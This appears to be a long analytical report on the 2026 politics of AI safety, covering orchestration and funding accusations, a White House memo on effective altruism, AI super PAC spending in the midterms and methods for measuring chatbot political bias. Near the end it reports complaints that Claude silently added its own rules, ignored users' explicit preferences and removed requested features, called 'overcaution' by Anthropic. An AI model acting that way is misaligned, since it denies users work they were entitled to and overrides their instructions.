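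Trump responded on 14 September by posting that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at an *All-In* conference, and repeated the charge to the audience over speakerphone.

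In an episode released the day before Amodei's essay, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the reaction to Coxon was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the threat open-source AI posed to the big companies. Sacks had earlier described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. By 16 September he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation itself, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

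The best evidence for orchestration came a week later. The technology publication Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation, but that sources said DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The story spread quickly on the right. SmokingJoe (2026) copied it to the forum Free Republic within hours, and *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) retold it for the conservative site RedState.

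If the unnamed sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and at least one publicist knew of his plans beforehand. That would justify calling the publicity "orchestrated", but it would not show that anyone had talked him into resigning or that he doubted what he wrote. His finances suggest he was sincere. He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and they could lose value if governments slowed the industry down.

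Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that companies under pressure to race would start to cut corners. Many headlines called him a "whistleblower", which is generous because he did not expose any misconduct. He made a forecast, which others can assess without trusting him.

Amodei's essay strengthened the accusation of regulatory capture. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's largest competitors had mostly opposed the bills it supported, which made it hard to believe that the bills served the big companies. But Altman and Musk both responded favourably to a plan under which the leading companies would agree on how fast to develop AI. Such coordination would preserve the leading company's position if every company slowed by the same amount, and Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial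 advantage".

Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, made this objection from outside the tech right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, making a profit and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wrote that the industry should not be policing itself, even if Amodei's worry is genuine. That is an argument for government rules, whereas Sacks uses the same conflict of interest to argue against them. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the means to defend itself.

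Trump's version of the accusation is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because the same rules can't both ruin Anthropic and let it dominate the market. In his posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks the companies want regulation because they would profit from it.

At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This was at least a small sacrifice for its position, and a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would not have gone first. But a market leader about to ask investors for money gives up little by waiting six weeks, especially if the delay makes it look responsible.

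### Hidden backers

In 2025, OpenAI looked for secret funding behind the safety groups. Musk had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, a sponsor of SB 1047. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that included his private messages about SB 53. The head of the Midas Project, another target, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

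Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was paying for it. That is a fair question to ask someone who joins a lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted messages about a California bill unrelated to Musk's claims. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

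A year later, critics suspected the same organisation of serving different interests. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner on 17 September 2026, reported that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that were publishing warnings about AI. It also examined the Tarbell Center, which funds fellowships for journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. In October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced the groups behind the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown.

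The calculation in the first section helps explain why shared funders could matter. In that example, one honest warning raised a listener's estimate of a danger from 10 per cent to 50. Three such warnings from people who reached their views independently should raise it to nearly 99 per cent, but if the second and third people are only repeating the first, it should stay at 50. A reader who hears from an advocacy group, a testing organisation and a newspaper reporter, without knowing that the same donor pays all three, may count one opinion three times. This can happen even if the donor never tells anybody what to write, but simply prefers to fund people who are already worried.

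On 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, 1,300 employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Its organisers acknowledged "organizational support" from two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. The fund mostly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

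| Link from donor to warning | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. | The fund's own account | Documented |
| The fund supports Encode. | Encode's website, as Wang reports | Documented |
| Encode helped to organise the letter. | The letter's acknowledgement | Documented |
| The fund's grants paid for Encode's work on the letter. | Encode's budget includes the fund's money | Inferred |
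| Tallinn wanted the letter because he had invested in Anthropic. | His investment | Inferred |
| A donor chose the letter's wording or its signatories. | None | Unsupported |

An Anthropic investor has documented links to a letter whose main demand Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up six weeks later, borrowing the letter's title for his plan. A reporter who quotes Encode on Anthropic's proposals should mention the connection. But each party disclosed its own part, so calling the connection "hidden" is an overstatement. The signatories also included employees of OpenAI, Google and other companies, who had no obvious reason to help their employers' competitor.

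The link through Guidelight is less convincing. Wang connects one of its leaders, Page Hedley, to effective altruism through his posts on the movement's forum, a talk at its 2016 conference and a job at Longview Philanthropy. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. These ties place him in the same social circles as Moskovitz's grant-makers, but they don't show that any of Moskovitz's money went to Guidelight.

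Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is much better known for promoting faster technological progress, so he is an unlikely participant in a plot to slow it down. Adler also donated to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds. Donors to the same committee probably agree about something, but that doesn't mean one is following the other's instructions.

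Wang also finds it suggestive that two members of Congress who had taken donations from Anthropic, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced AI bills two days after the Hugging Face disclosure. Because the donations went to members of both parties, they are not evidence that Anthropic was seeking help for one party.

To show that donors controlled findings, an investigator would need evidence such as a grant agreement that let the donor edit reports, a draft that changed after a donor complained, or an evaluator who lost money for publishing a result the donor disliked. None of the investigations produced such evidence. The most alarming fact of the summer also came from outside the network. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, even though it had good reason to keep that secret.

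The donors' influence is therefore probably over how much work gets done and who does it. Without Coefficient Giving and Tallinn, there would be fewer researchers testing models, fewer advocates explaining the results and fewer reporters covering AI. Tarbell's fellows work for newsroom editors who can reject their stories, but a newspaper that gets an AI reporter for free will still run more stories about AI. Industry money likewise pays for more lobbyists and campaigns on the other side, so readers have reason to ask both sides to disclose their funding.

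### The White House memo

An outside political adviser to Trump wrote a memo on effective altruism that began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Scoop* that the adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and future people over the living. The adviser named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, along with his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband used to run a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

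The caricature has some basis. Effective altruists try to give equal weight to people in other countries, and many extend moral concern to animals and to people not yet born. A few study whether shrimp can suffer. Someone with these values could reasonably accept slower economic growth in America to slightly reduce the chance of human extinction. It would also be reasonable for an American voter to reject that tradeoff. If officials take advice from people with such unusual priorities, voters have an interest in knowing it.

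Anthropic responded by distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said that he is not a member. These denials are about a label, and they are not entirely convincing. Effective altruism has no membership list, and Anthropic took early money from Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and Moskovitz, who all supported the movement. In *Reason*, Petti describes both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders as heavily influenced by it. Anthropic would be more believable if it admitted the influence and explained where it disagrees with the movement.

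But the rest of the memo is guilt by association. It lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", which would all alarm a conservative reader, without tying any of them directly to Amodei. It also mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to those subjects. Anthropic's main requests of the government, such as published safety plans and outside evaluators, do not mention animals or abortion.

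The case for preventing an AI catastrophe also doesn't depend on unusual ethics. Suppose a policy would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. There are about 340 million Americans, so on average the policy would save 340,000 Americans alive today. A president who cared only about them would still want it at a reasonable price. The disagreement is over whether the risk is anywhere near that large and whether the policy would reduce it. Hubinger has put the risk of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, while Trump says there is none. The memo's author offered nothing to help decide between them.

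The memo is also a weak basis for calling AI safety left-wing, because much of the left shares the tech right's dislike of effective altruism. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor, with money in an AI company, who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". Socialists made similar complaints for years before SB 1047.

Some of Trump's allies objected to Amodei on more personal grounds. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had earlier advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Others complained that Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and strange Californians. The complaint about staff alleges affiliation bias in its simplest form. It may well describe the staff accurately, but it has no bearing on whether their tests of AI models are sound.

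### Censorship under another name

Many conservatives remember that around 2020, disinformation researchers advised social media companies, which removed posts and suspended accounts. Some fear that the same people have moved into AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes this argument, describing a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use alarm about safety to become overseers of a new technology.

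Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who studies how the public could help govern AI. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Trump or simply restoring his account. Facebook could delay Trump's posts for seven days, limit how many he made, have experts review them first, or turn off comments and sharing. It could also require people who wanted to see a post that broke the rules to watch instructional material and answer questions about it, an idea Ovadya called "literacy friction". In May 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on applications to Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for chatbots. The programme's sample questions included how a chatbot should handle public figures and disputed views.

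At least one person, Ovadya, did move from advising on political speech to advising an AI company about something similar. Conservatives can fairly object to a quiz on disinformation that people must pass before reading a politician's posts. But the committee advised on who should receive research grants, and the subject was what chatbots should say, not whether an AI system might escape its developers' control or help someone build a weapon. Ovadya's case is about content moderation, which the Foundation for Freedom Online treats as the same thing as frontier safety.

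The foundation's other main target is METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents can work on their own and whether they behave dangerously. The foundation's evidence of political bias at METR is thin. It cites the chief executive's arguments for open borders and METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half of its money from the federal government. But an opinion about immigration does not affect how long an AI agent takes to finish a programming task. Federal funding is also weak evidence of left-wing bias, because by September 2026 the federal government had been under Trump's control for 20 months.

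The foundation makes a better point about incentives. It argues that safety organisations investigate alarming incidents, that the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators, and that investors in AI companies also fund the institutions that assess them. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. In August, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In September, Amodei cited it as a reason for companies to admit embedded evaluators and gave METR as an example of one. METR's influence would grow if governments adopted his plan.

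Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. His plan is weaker than that arrangement because bank supervisors work for a public authority and the bank does not choose them. METR is a private organisation, and in the voluntary stage of the plan Anthropic would decide whom to let in. METR's stated policy in 2025 was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free computing credits and access to models. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to enter still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The risk is that METR would be too lenient with Anthropic, almost the reverse of what the foundation fears.

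An evaluator could become a censor if the law let it block models for poor "alignment" but did not define the word. Amodei wants evaluators to assess alignment, which roughly means whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend and shares the right values. Someone has to decide which values are right, and a future administration could stretch the undefined term to cover political opinions, as Biden's order stretched red-teaming to cover "discriminatory outputs". Critics on the left also have reason to worry, because a Republican administration could use the same power against views it dislikes.

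Congress could prevent this by listing the dangers that evaluators may test for and forbidding them to judge a model's political views. Britain has already done something similar by telling its AI Security Institute not to work on bias or freedom of speech.

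## Which parties and candidates do the two sides fund?

Trump's allies complained that Anthropic employed too many liberals. Campaign finance records are one way to check this, and to check the politics of the people complaining. Federal candidates must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. Super PACs must also name their donors and report what they spend for or against each candidate. The main gap is nonprofits registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which can give money to a super PAC without disclosing where it came from. Each side of the AI dispute has such a group.

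### What employees gave

Anthropic's employees gave mainly to Democrats and to committees that want stricter rules for AI. Transformer's *Anthropic*, part of a tracker built from federal filings, counts $5.29 million in personal donations to candidates and committees involved in AI policy. (The Tarbell Center, whose journalism fellowships critics attacked, publishes Transformer, but anyone can check its figures against the filings.) The three candidates who received the most, all Democrats running for the House, were Alex Bores ($263,000), Scott Wiener ($202,199), and Manny Rutinel ($191,863). Defending Our Values, a super PAC that supports Republicans, got $105,000.

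The largest sum, $3.15 million, went to Public First, a super PAC that works with both parties, but most of it probably ended up on the Democratic side. Public First passed $4.05 million to its Democratic affiliate, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and only $300,000 to its Republican one, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. The timing of the donations also suggests that the money went mostly to the Democratic side. Citation Needed's *Public First*, from a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists $1 million from Amodei in May 2026 and another $2.15 million from four of his technical staff between 8 and 11 June, two weeks before Bores's primary.

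OpenAI's employees and its president gave to opposite sides. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) compared the donations of OpenAI and Anthropic staff with those of their bosses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the main super PAC network opposed to strict AI rules. Two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance and another gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, both committees that supported Bores. Sixteen employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores, and seventeen gave $93,000 to Wiener.

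Those gifts add up to $584,000, about a fortieth of what the Brockmans gave. Most of the OpenAI donors therefore gave to the side that favors regulation, but nearly all of the money went to the other side.

Google's employees gave much less. Transformer lists $274,451 from them, about 93 per cent of it to Democrats. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican, received $18,500.

The complaint about Anthropic's staff has some support, at least for those who donate. These lists can't show whether staff at Google and OpenAI, or AI workers in general, lean the same way, because they include only recipients connected with AI policy. The Google employees on them may be the ones who worry most about safety. An Anthropic engineer who gave to the Democratic National Committee, or to a Republican senator with no interest in AI, would not appear. The best-known AI safety candidates of 2026 were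 also Democrats seeking safely Democratic seats in Manhattan and San Francisco, so a donor who cared only about AI would have given to them just as a loyal Democrat would.

A smaller flaw is that the method matches donors to companies by the employer they report, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains. Anna Brockman's half of the couple's $25 million has no employer listed, so a search for OpenAI's name would miss it.

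A few rich people also dominate the totals. Six gifts to Public First make up three-fifths of the money from Anthropic's staff, and the OpenAI employees who gave to Bores and Wiener are a tiny fraction of that company's staff. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that these employees give so much because of their very high pay and the influence of effective altruism. Neither applies to most people who want AI regulated. Anthropic's ordinary donors seem to prefer the company's own committee, AnthroPAC. It received 384 contributions from employees, averaging about $940, and planned to support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

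Critics can get a far more partisan number by including donations from Anthropic's investors and board members, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* does. An investor may have put money into Anthropic only for profit, so that investor's donations are weak evidence of the politics of the people who test the models.

### Who pays for the super PACs

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people gave nearly all of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each. Mills also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, who had lobbied against SB 1047. Leading the Future spends through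 Think Big in Democratic contests and through American Mission in Republican ones. Late in the campaign it added a third committee, Building the Future, to help candidates who favour data centres.

Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that its central nonprofit, Public First Action, is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its super PACs copy its rival's structure, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First itself for both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million that summer. Anthropic said the group would work with Republicans, Democrats and independents who shared its priorities, such as making AI companies more transparent.

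But Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). If the nonprofit complied, others paid for the advertisements. Anthropic's money could still support campaigns indirectly, because a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on them.

In June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, of which Anthropic had then given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the donors behind the other $60 million are not publicly known, so their politics could be anything. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy in a movement that demands openness from AI companies. Leading the Future has an equally secretive nonprofit,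 Build American AI. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, also filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid who made their advertisements by sending over 90 per cent of their spending through two Delaware corporations (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

Several smaller committees also want AI regulated. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funds You Can Push Back. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and on unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together has a leader who came from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage classes the last two as AI populists, who want to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. The accusation of partisanship fits these two groups well, but they are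 not typical of AI safety advocates.

### How much went to each party

Gage's guide, updated three days after the November election, put AI committees' spending on federal candidates at $72.3 million. The tech right had spent $27.9 million of that, and the safety and populist committees had spent $44.4 million.

The first of those two figures is too low, because Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counted $37.6 million from that network alone by early December. The difference is close to the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election, so Gage's figure probably missed much of the late spending. The newer count raises the total to about $82 million. Public First's committees had spent $26.4 million by 1 December, so the smaller groups account for roughly $18 million of the $44.4 million.

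Super PACs had to file their post-election reports by 3 December. These reports should change the spending counts above little, because those counts rely on notices that committees must file within a day of large late purchases. The reports matter more for identifying donors. On 1 December, the tracker's pages for Public First's two party committees listed receipts only up to 30 September, so they omitted donations made in the last weeks of the campaign.

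Either way, the safety and populist committees outspent the tech right on federal candidates, though this does not make them the richer side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms, more than twice what the committees spent on federal candidates. Citation Needed's *Companies*, which counts every kind of political giving linked to 18 AI firms, attributes 47 per cent of the $199 million total to Andreessen Horowitz and 10 per cent to Anthropic.

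The two main networks divided their spending as follows. Public First's percentages come from adding up Transformer's candidate lists for the network's two party committees.

| Spending on federal candidates | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6M (28%) | $17.9M (68%) |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8M (50%) | $7.0M (27%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2M (22%) | $0 |
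| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4M (5%) |
| Total | $37.6M | $26.4M |
| Share supporting Republicans, leaving out the Bores race | 64% | 62% |

Outside Bores's Manhattan district, Public First and Leading the Future favoured Republicans to almost the same degree. Public First spent $11.3 million on other candidates, of which $7 million supported Republicans and $2.9 million supported Democrats. Its overall spending leans Democratic because it also spent $15 million on Bores, a Democrat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, and $18.8 million of its other $29.4 million supported Republicans.

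Leaving out Bores favors Public First, since what a group spends most on usually shows what it cares about. But a network with no interest in party would have defended him too. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Leading the Future had made him its main target.

Money in the opposition row did not always help the other party. All $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against a Democrat went into a Democratic primary, where it could only help another Democrat. More than half of Public First's spending against Republicans likewise targeted rivals of Republicans it preferred. The exception was $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, which helped a Democrat take his seat.

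Very little of this money could have decided which party controlled Congress. Sledge found, a week before the election, that only 5 per cent of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In a safe seat, a donor who wants an ally in Congress has to support someone from the party that always wins there. That may be why Leading the Future had supported only Republicans in Texas by mid-March (The Texas Tribune, 2026), while it supported several Democrats in New York and Illinois.

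A committee's split between the parties is a poor guide to its donors' politics. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024, yet their money also helped elect Democrats. The split does show that neither network treats AI as a one-party issue.

### Alex Bores

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. Together, the two networks spent more than a third of their federal candidate money that year on this race.

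| Group | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | For Bores | $15.0M |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2M |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | Nearly $0.3M |
| Employees of Anthropic | Direct gifts to Bores | $263,000 |
| Employees of OpenAI | Direct gifts to Bores | $86,000 |

Think Big called Bores's legislation "ideological and politically motivated", according to Common Dreams. Its advertisements instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. They made a left-wing argument to Manhattan Democrats, although the network behind them, Leading the Future, counts a Palantir co-founder among its backers. The advertisements are therefore weak evidence of the network's own views, beyond its opposition to Bores.

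In the early weeks, when the groups had spent only $2.55 million, each network gave reporters a poll that made its own campaign look successful. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* noted that the two polls had starkly different results.

Bores came second. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. According to a headline in Fortune's *Political donations*, the whole "proxy war" cost $27 million, and the winner told both companies to get lost.

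Both networks have reason to be disappointed. Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who wrote the law it disliked, but the district still chose someone who supports AI safety. Leading the Future may have mainly wanted to influence other politicians. It copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished a few opponents to deter the rest. Spending reports can't show whether legislators now avoid AI bills because of what happened to Bores.

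### What the money achieved in November

Both networks were more cautious after June. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on candidates in safe seats, so the races below are more informative.

| Race | Who the networks supported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: Darline Graham (R), $5.2M | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: Aaron Flint (R), $0.6M | Lost |
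| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: Laurie Buckhout (R), $0.5M in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: Scott Singer (R), $0.9M | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: Rhett Marques (R), $1.0M | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: against Gabe Evans (R), $0.6M | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
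| Ohio, 7th district | Public First: Brian Poindexter (D), $0.6M | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: Pete Ricketts (R), $0.3M in the primary | Won |

Spending in Florida's 25th district was the reverse of what the usual accusations would predict. The safety network spent $857,000 supporting a Republican and another $740,000 opposing one of his Republican rivals. The tech right's network supported the Democrat.

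Democrats won seven of these eight races, regardless of which network backed which candidate. In the eighth, Ricketts beat an independent. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave, and spending by groups with no special interest in AI supports this warning. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, the main Republican super PAC for the Senate spent $345 million in races called by mid-November, and only 3 per cent of it went to the winning side. All of the spending by its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, did. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion in those general-election races, of which Leading the Future's roughly $10 million was about 0.3 per cent.

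Graham's defeat is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate who takes it. She was a Republican in South Carolina, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and Kansas that night, and it would take a poll of South Carolina voters to know how many cared who paid for Graham's advertisements.

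Much of the talk about a disaster for technology money concerns cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Cryptocurrency committees had spent more than $64 million on one of those, Ohio's Senate race.

The populist committees claimed a perfect record because all their targets lost. They counted eleven, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on two lists, so there were ten. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The swing against Republicans doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

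Safety advocates could also point to Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi had opposed the bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and said it would be back in 2028.

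## Do AI models lean left, and are safety advocates responsible?

Vice-President Vance, who had raised ideological bias in AI in Paris in 2025, returned to the subject at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, four weeks after the midterm elections. He said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely progressive and extremely secular. He also said they will "embed their worldview" in every answer unless they become accountable to Americans, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares news coverage of the speech, adds that he wants Congress to pass free-speech protections for AI. He thinks that without them the next Democratic president will preside over the worst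 censorship in American history.

Vance inferred that the models' output is biased from the political affiliations of the people behind them. Campaign donations partly support his description of those people, at least at Anthropic. Donations don't show whether the output is biased, but researchers have tested that directly.

His one example was that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could no longer report an intruder's race or gender. Webindia123 gives no source for this story, and Semblen notes that news outlets repeated it without further detail. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a few days earlier. The founder of a dating platform wrote on X that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had sabotaged a feature for estimating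 IQ. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to a wave of such complaints by saying that nobody had trained Claude to sabotage work. The company said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

Vance may have heard about a separate incident, or the dating story may have changed in the retelling. To check his version, an investigator would need the homeowner's instructions and the code before and after Claude changed it. If Claude removed the feature against the owner's wishes, that is a fault, and conservatives could reasonably see it as political. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether Claude would be equally resistant to a request that offended conservatives.

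Four days after the speech, Molloy (2026) replied in the New Republic article *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk, the man Vance exempted, is "the one guy who's been caught doing it". There is good evidence that Musk has pushed his chatbot, Grok, to the right. That doesn't refute Vance, though, because the other models could still lean left.

### How researchers measure a slant

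The earliest method was to give chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), the political quizzes that people take online. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) describes the typical result as left-libertarian.

Researchers now put less weight on these quizzes. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they didn't have to choose from a list, and that small changes in wording could also change their answers. Few people use chatbots this way. They ask for an explanation of a policy or help with an essay, and a model can do that fairly however it answers a quiz.

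Stray thinks it matters more whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions. In an experiment from early 2024 that he describes, conversations with several models moved people towards voting for Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. He does not count the shift as proof of bias, because people should sometimes change their minds when they hear a better argument. The shift would be objectionable if the models had left out important facts or misrepresented the other side.

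A second method asks people to rate the answers. Stray proposes that people on each side of a dispute say whether an answer fairly includes their view, even if it includes other views too. The best answer is the one that wins the highest approval that both sides can share. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers about gun control:

| Answer | Approval from gun-rights supporters | Approval from gun-control supporters |
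|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average approval, 55 per cent, but most gun-rights supporters feel it misrepresents them. Stray's rule selects B. The rule works less well on the most bitter disputes, where people tend to see even careful answers as hostile to their side, and Stray accepts that the best available answer might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side. Someone also has to decide which views to include, since few people want a geography answer that satisfies believers in a flat earth.

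The third method is the paired prompt. For example, a tester asks a chatbot for a 300-word newspaper article arguing that states should require photo identification to vote, and then, in a fresh conversation, for one arguing that they should not. The chatbot might write both articles, but open the first with a warning that such laws may suppress minority votes and support its argument only with generalities. A grader who does not know what the tester hopes to find then gives each article up to three points on each of four criteria.

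| Criterion | Article for photo ID | Article against photo ID |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task requested | 3 | 3 |
| Gives specific evidence | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves out warnings nobody asked for | 0 | 3 |
| Describes opponents fairly | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

The gap is four points out of twelve in favour of the left-leaning article. One pair is weak evidence, so the tester repeats the exercise on many subjects. If 30 pairs out of 100 favour the left by four points, 10 favour the right by four, and the rest are level, the average gap is (30 × 4 − 10 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0.8 points towards the left. If 20 pairs had favoured each side by four points, the model would be erratic but have no overall lean.

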